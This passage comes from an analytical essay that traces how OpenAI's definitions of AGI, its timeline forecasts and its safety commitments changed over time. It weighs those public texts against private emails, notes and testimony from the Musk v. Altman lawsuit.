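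Suppose a program can answer any question in science, law, medicine or engineering better than the best specialist, but acts only when asked and stops once it has answered. Hospitals would consult it all day but would still need people to examine patients, notice when one was getting worse and decide what to ask. The program would be AGI by the 2023 definition because it is generally smarter than people, but not by the Charter's, because it is not highly autonomous and leaves most of the work to people. In 2018 Brockman gave Congress starting companies, making business deals and writing books as examples of economically valuable work. Of these, the program could only write books.

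The 2023 definition is easier to meet in this respect but harder to test. Economists can count jobs and wages, but there is no agreed measure of being generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not say it had replaced the older definition, which is still in the Charter, so the company has had two public definitions since 2023.

In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered another description, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He added in a footnote that he did not mean to change any definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Matching people in many fields is less demanding than outperforming them at most work. A month earlier he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", without saying which traditional definition he meant.

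This makes the company's forecasts hard to compare. A forecaster might expect programs to match people in many fields by 2028 and to outperform them at most work by 2038. If that person used the Charter's definition one year and Altman's the next, their date for AGI would move ten years closer even though their expectations hadn't changed.

### What was new in 2023

The table gives the earliest known statement of each idea by OpenAI or one of its leaders. Some of the ideas might appear earlier in an old interview.

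| Idea in the 2023 posts | Earliest statement | What had changed by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as the goal | OpenAI's mission page, about 2017 | The definition |
| Existential risk | *Machine intelligence, part 1*, early 2015 | The company now said it as well as Altman |
| Regulation of the most advanced AI | Altman, March 2015 | An explicit exemption for weaker systems |
| Sharing the wealth | Brockman, November 2016, in general terms; Altman's "American Equity", November 2017, as yearly payments | Less detail than in 2017 or 2021 |
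| Self-improving AI | *Machine intelligence, part 1*, early 2015 | Very little |
| Iterative deployment | OpenAI, May 2019, as "staged release" | New systems instead of larger versions of one model |
| Using AI to help align AI | OpenAI's work on debate between AI systems, May 2018 | AI would also suggest new methods of alignment |
| Cooperation near the end | OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | All leading developers might slow down together |
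| Audits | Altman, March 2015, as outside reviews of code | Audits before each release |
| An international authority | OpenAI, May 2023 | New |
| A ten-year horizon | Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything", March 2021, for particular jobs | It now covered expert skill in most domains |

Only the international authority has no real predecessor. In 2015 Altman wanted every government to regulate, and in 2018 Brockman wanted governments to coordinate, starting with shared ways of measuring AI progress, but neither proposed a body with power over developers in every country. When a congressman asked Brockman in 2018 whether the government needed a specific agency for AI, he replied that existing ones were well set up for the job. The question was about AI in general, so his answer doesn't contradict the post he signed in 2023, but it suggests that OpenAI had not consistently favored a special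 regulator since 2015.

The two numerical limits in the 2023 posts, on the growth of compute and capability, were also new, as was the idea of public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. These additions mostly concern how rival developers could restrain one another.

Brockman described a joint project like the one in "Governance of superintelligence" in June 2018, when he told Congress that companies, "and hopefully governments", needed to be able to come together "under one roof in some form" before building AGI. He went further than the Charter had two months earlier, because a joint project would include everyone, while the Charter's stop-and-assist clause deals with one rival at a time.

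OpenAI had also been working on AI that supervises other AI. In the debate method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The hope is that the person can recognise the better argument even if they couldn't find the answer alone. Brockman described it to Congress as a way for people to monitor advanced systems. OpenAI's August 2022 post on its approach to alignment, published three months before ChatGPT, described a more ambitious step, having AI do alignment research itself.

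The ten-year forecast of May 2023 departed less from earlier statements than it appears to in the table. In 2018, Brockman had refused to rule out that a few more years of growing compute would produce AGI. "Conceivable" within ten years is hardly a stronger claim. The later post added a specific timeframe that readers could hold the signatories to, and a description of what the systems would do.

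OpenAI warned of existential risk much more strongly in 2023 than it had as a non-profit. In 2018 Brockman told Congress that the core danger of AGI was rapid change, and recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". In 2019 he and Sutskever listed the risks as AGI with badly specified goals, malicious users, and an economy that grows without improving people's lives. Neither text mentioned extinction. Even in 2023, the company's warnings were milder than Altman's in 2015, when he wrote that surviving superhuman machines "may not be possible". Altman's fear predated ChatGPT, but OpenAI's official texts had left it out for some years, perhaps because the company was recruiting, raising money and addressing legislators.

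OpenAI's leaders seem to have changed their minds about when to deal with the risks of AGI. In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever argued that these risks needed attention before anyone created AGI, because powerful systems are hard to change once people are using them, as with security on the internet. In 2023 OpenAI instead stressed how little anyone can learn by planning in advance. The two views are compatible if early systems are weak enough that mistakes do little harm, but by 2023 OpenAI was relying far more on correcting mistakes after release.

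### A chatbot as the main route to the public

None of the early texts predicted that most people would first encounter advanced AI through a chatbot, or that OpenAI would be the company selling it. OpenAI did list "more capable dialogue agents" when it announced GPT-2, but as one of several likely applications, between writing assistants and translation. The start-up Hugging Face built a conversational demonstration on GPT-2 within months.

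In 2019 OpenAI also still planned to license its technology instead of building a product, and it expected other companies to deal with the customers. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its technology but had no obligation to, and that the purpose of licensing was to pay for its work on AGI.

The closest anticipation of ChatGPT was Altman's April 2022 post on DALL·E 2. He expected people to increasingly use computers by saying what they wanted in ordinary language, and imagined an "AI office worker" that took requests as a person does. He also noted that AI seemed to be reaching creative work before physical work, the opposite of what most people had expected ten years earlier. In a March 2021 essay, he had predicted that AI would do assembly-line work well before it made scientific discoveries, so he was also correcting part of his own forecast.

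Altman recalled in January 2025 that OpenAI had watched developers try its models on a test page and noticed that they really enjoyed talking to the model. The company built a demonstration around that and called it "Chat With GPT-3.5" until shortly before the launch. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always known some tipping point would come and was surprised that ChatGPT was it, and that when the founders started, they had no idea they would have to build a product company. The 2019 announcement supports the last recollection, though people's memories of what they expected are often unreliable.

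In May 2024 he described a larger misjudgement. The founders had thought that OpenAI would create AI and use it to produce benefits for the world, but it now looked as though other people would use the AI to produce those benefits themselves. The original idea helps explain why the Charter refers to "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment", as though a few people would decide on deployment once AGI existed. By 2023 OpenAI was deploying AI systems every few months, yet the main text of "Planning for AGI and beyond" mentions ChatGPT only once.

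## What emails, notes and testimony show about the expectations behind the texts

OpenAI wrote about AGI while it was recruiting researchers, raising money and advising governments. It would have had reasons to publish similar texts even if its leaders doubted they could build AGI, so the texts may be weak evidence of what they believed.

Merchant (2024) gives the most detailed support for this objection in *AI Generated Business*. OpenAI used the term AGI most often at crucial points in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind the press how much was at stake. It put AGI at the centre of its mission less than a year before creating a for-profit arm, and put "beneficial AGI" in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Its warnings also help sell the product, because managers who want to save on labour may be attracted to something so powerful, and the company that warns about it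 looks like the safest seller. After "Planning for AGI and beyond" came out, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy", according to Futurism's *Experts slam OpenAI's meaningless new promises about AGI*.

However, Merchant does not accuse OpenAI's leaders of pretending. At an event in 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money and would ask its AI for a way once the AI was intelligent enough. The audience laughed, and Altman insisted that he believed it. Merchant accepts that he did, and that many people at OpenAI clearly believed in the risks of AI too, but thinks their sincerity doesn't matter because the risks serve as marketing either way.

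A text is evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would have been less likely to write it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders seriously expected AGI. If leaders who expected it had a 90% chance of publishing something like the Charter, and leaders who didn't had a 60% chance, the Charter should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. A private note might have a 40% chance of existing if they expected AGI and only a 5% chance if they didn't. Finding that note would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

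Private records are strong evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected only when the writer had little to gain from writing them. An email to a donor, for example, can be as much of a sales pitch as a blog post.

### The lawsuit that brought the records out

Most of the records are public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its founding mission by adding a for-profit arm. Emails and messages came out in the court documents, and OpenAI published more in March and December 2024 to defend itself. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts both sets in order. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in a ruling that quoted Greg Brockman's private notes, as Fortune (2026) reported.

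The trial ended on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and they did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the case, and Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

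The verdict did not settle whether the founders meant what they said in public. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled it, because the dispute was about OpenAI's structure. People can break a promise to run a non-profit and still sincerely expect AGI.

The records are also a biased sample. Musk wanted to show that his co-founders were greedy, and OpenAI wanted to show that Musk himself had favoured a for-profit. Neither had much reason to look for emails about when AGI would arrive. Several emails in the records have long redactions.

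### Google, talent and openness

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. In that case, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and said the project would support all regulation. He had publicly called for regulation of superhuman AI less than three months earlier. He gave no date for AI's arrival in the email.

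A month later Altman described the proposed mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. When OpenAI launched that December, it told the public it wanted to advance "digital intelligence", which sounds much less ambitious. So the founders had been aiming at AGI for almost three years before the Charter. This suggests that OpenAI did not adopt AGI as a goal for marketing reasons, though it may well have started to advertise the goal for those reasons.

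The email also contains an early version of an argument from the 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence", that trying to stop the technology would probably fail. Altman was proposing to start an AI company in May 2015, so the argument was already convenient for him. The post left out the rivalry with Google.

Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2016 he told Brockman by email that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another email three days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two to three years, though perhaps not 50%.

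The emails also show that the founders planned their publicity carefully. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", Musk wrote to Altman three days before the launch. Brockman cared most that the announcement appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, but according to OPB he gave only $38 million in the first years. Altman had suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could say the work had led him to think about the subject.

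The founders privately expected OpenAI to share less over time, but did not tell the public. In January 2016, someone sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay that criticised OpenAI's plan to share its work. Ilya Sutskever replied to the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

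Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish. It did not mention that this might be temporary, at a time when saying so would have made hiring harder. It acknowledged the possibility on its mission page by about 2017 and forecast the change in the Charter. That forecast was sincere, since OpenAI's leaders had held the view for more than two years. Readers of the later texts therefore have reason to look for inconvenient expectations that OpenAI may have left out, as well as claims that it may have exaggerated.

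### How soon the founders expected AGI

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By 12 July 2017 he had changed his mind, and wrote to Musk and Brockman that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". This supports OpenAI's later account, written during the lawsuit, that it realised in 2017 how much computing power it would need.

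Sutskever's July email contains the most specific private forecast. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, a 10,000-fold increase after four. By about mid-2021, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm. He did not say how large that chance was. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, so AGI might arrive between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

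He also thought that within three years, by July 2020, robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. Only the chatbots arrived close to on time. OpenAI did not solve the Navier–Stokes problem until September 2026, when robotics was still far from solved. Sutskever was even more optimistic about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. He expected OpenAI to solve that problem completely by the end of August, but researchers were still working on it years later.

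The email was partly a request for money, since Musk was OpenAI's main donor and Sutskever was asking for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. But its mistakes look more like real overconfidence than an attempt to impress Musk, because it would have been unwise to promise a result he could check in seven weeks only to impress him.

Brockman gave a longer horizon on 31 January 2018, a few hours after Musk had told him that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever were able to convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", meaning by January 2028. He gave no probability, and "can really happen" is not much stronger than the "conceivable" of 2023. In the Charter, ten weeks later, OpenAI wrote only that the timeline was uncertain. That is compatible with what Brockman wrote, but he and Sutskever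 were giving possible donors and investors a number of years that OpenAI did not give the public.

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, spoke to Altman and wrote to Musk on 23 April, two weeks after the Charter came out. She reported that the rapid improvement of the program that played Dota was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her account is second-hand and gives no date for AGI, but it fits what Brockman told Congress two months later, that AGI might come sooner than most people expected.

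None of these dates came from Altman, who wrote or co-wrote three of the four public texts. His email to Musk of 17 December 2018 was more modest than Sutskever's. He hoped that in 2019 OpenAI's language models would write short stories and produce "a good dialogue bot". GPT-2 could write stories within two months of the email, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until almost four years after it.

The best evidence on timing comes from OpenAI's employees, who weren't trying to raise money. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that they voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely, but half thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035.

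The vote gives something close to a median forecast, which none of the public texts contains. The wide disagreement suggests that Brockman and Sutskever were being honest when they wrote in March 2019 that it was hard to know how far away AGI was. Altman's 2021 essay is also consistent with the vote, since he expected machines to do almost everything in the decades after 2031.

An employee who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, with the yearly chance staying constant until it arrived, would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 37%. If OpenAI's leaders held similar views in May 2023, they could have used a stronger word than "conceivable". But the vote took place at least three years earlier, it was about AGI rather than expert skill in most domains, and we don't know how the leaders voted.

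### Money and the moral high ground

Brockman's private notes are the records least likely to have been written for effect. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". When he testified about the $1B question in May 2026, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

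Brockman's notes are good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but not that he was pretending to believe in AGI. Someone who hopes to make a billion dollars from an AI laboratory presumably expects it to build something very valuable, though not necessarily AGI.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman to explain why they were hesitating. They said Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whereas they thought OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and compared this to the attitude of AI experts who don't worry about safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

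Musk ended the talks that day and threatened to stop funding OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever had risked losing their richest backer over who would control AGI, a technology that did not exist. That is stronger evidence that they believed in AGI than anything in the Charter. But a line about "the economics" in Brockman's notes weakens this evidence, because it suggests that they also had a financial reason to resist Musk's terms.

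In the same 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's reasons for working on AGI: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" In 2023 the three of them signed "Governance of superintelligence."

Brockman's January 2018 email shows that marketing and belief could go together. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. To keep it, he thought OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety and show that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". It should also give governments unbiased advice, since they often mistrusted what companies told them. He wrote that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". The Charter that April included both this principle and the worry about a race.

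The Charter was therefore partly a way for a small laboratory to compete with Google. However, Brockman gave a reason for the safety work unrelated to OpenAI's reputation: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. OpenAI did not publish that forecast, and in July 2023 it gave its Superalignment team another four years.

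When OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it anticipated needing substantial resources, it was already looking for investors. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in an investment that Altman was designing. It would pay them up to 50 times their stake if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". When the capped-profit company opened a year later, the limit for its first investors was 100 times their stake.

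These talks strengthen Merchant's point about the timing of the Charter. The point is less convincing as a general pattern. OpenAI needed new money for most of 2017 to 2023, so almost anything it published about AGI would have appeared near an attempt to raise funds.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before publication. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work. OpenAI then dropped the word "creative", which made the definition harder to meet. A system that outperformed people at design, writing and research but could not nurse patients or lay bricks might have met the draft definition but not the published one. The emails contain no reason for the change, but they show that OpenAI had not settled its definition of AGI a week before publishing its commitment to build it safely.

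### Dario Amodei's notes on the promise to stop

Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and kept more than 200 pages of notes. The New Yorker reported on them in April 2026, and Tech Brew summarised the article. The notes show that Amodei had pushed for the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which he called "merge and assist". Keeping it was his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger.

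A few months earlier, Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. The draft said OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". If Amodei's account is right, OpenAI then gave one investor, Microsoft, the power to block such a merger, which makes the clause a much weaker sign of what OpenAI was prepared to sacrifice.

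The notes, as reported, contain no date or probability for AGI. Amodei's demand suggests that he took seriously the possibility of another laboratory building AGI first. We can't infer the same about the executives who accepted the veto. They may have thought that OpenAI would never need the clause, or that it had no chance of building AGI without Microsoft's money.

Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and wrote in the same notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Sutskever also criticised Altman, and the first item in one memo's list of behaviour that he said Altman consistently exhibited is "Lying". These accusations are a reason to trust Altman's unsupported statements less. But the allegations behind the attempt to remove him were about what he had told colleagues, including about safety procedures, not whether he expected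 AGI.

### Altman's messages of October 2022

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing an open language model that would be about as capable as GPT-3 and run on an ordinary person's computer. He wanted to do this before the rival AI company Stability or someone else did. According to the passage Willison (2026) quoted, Altman thought such a release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He gave no date or probability for AGI.

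OpenAI would have given up very little, because it had finished training GPT-4 that August and the model it was thinking of giving away would have been far behind its best.

Less than five months later, in "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI listed open-sourcing among the ways it wanted to promote the use of AI, and said that wider access would lead to "decentralized power". In the email, Altman gave nearly the opposite reason for the same policy, since power becomes less decentralised if new companies can't raise money. A defender could say that fewer competitors would reduce racing, which OpenAI had worried about since 2018, and that fewer open models would reduce misuse. Altman may have had that in mind, but he mentions neither in the quoted passage.

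Altman's private and public statements about OpenAI's capped-profit structure agreed. On 23 October Musk texted him to complain that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had needed too much capital to remain as it was, and that this structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI made the same claim in the February post. The reply is only modest support for the public version, because Altman was defending himself to an angry former donor and had asked Zilis to read the message before he sent it.

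### The people Altman thanked

Altman thanked 33 people for reading drafts of "Moore's Law for Everything", including Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, both future founders of Anthropic, which was announced two months after the essay appeared. Clark also read a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", when he was already working for a competitor. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two OpenAI board members who voted to remove Altman nine months later, read a draft of it too.

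Altman was therefore showing his plans to people who took AGI seriously and were capable of disagreeing with him. They thought the drafts worth reading, which suggests that people who later fell out over how to build AGI and whom to trust had shared a concern about its possibility. Not all of them agreed with him. Nate Soares, who appears in the same list as Toner, published his objections.

Acknowledgements can also serve as publicity. Astral Codex Ten compares OpenAI to an imaginary ExxonMobil that says it has consulted the world's top environmental activists and will follow their advice. A list of respected safety researchers could reassure readers in the same way, whatever they had said about the draft.

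Toner's vote is equally poor evidence that she rejected the expectations in the post, because the board's complaint was about Altman's honesty. Anthropic's founders provide better evidence of what people at OpenAI expected. They left OpenAI and raised $124 million to build powerful general AI systems themselves, and they had no reason to promote OpenAI.
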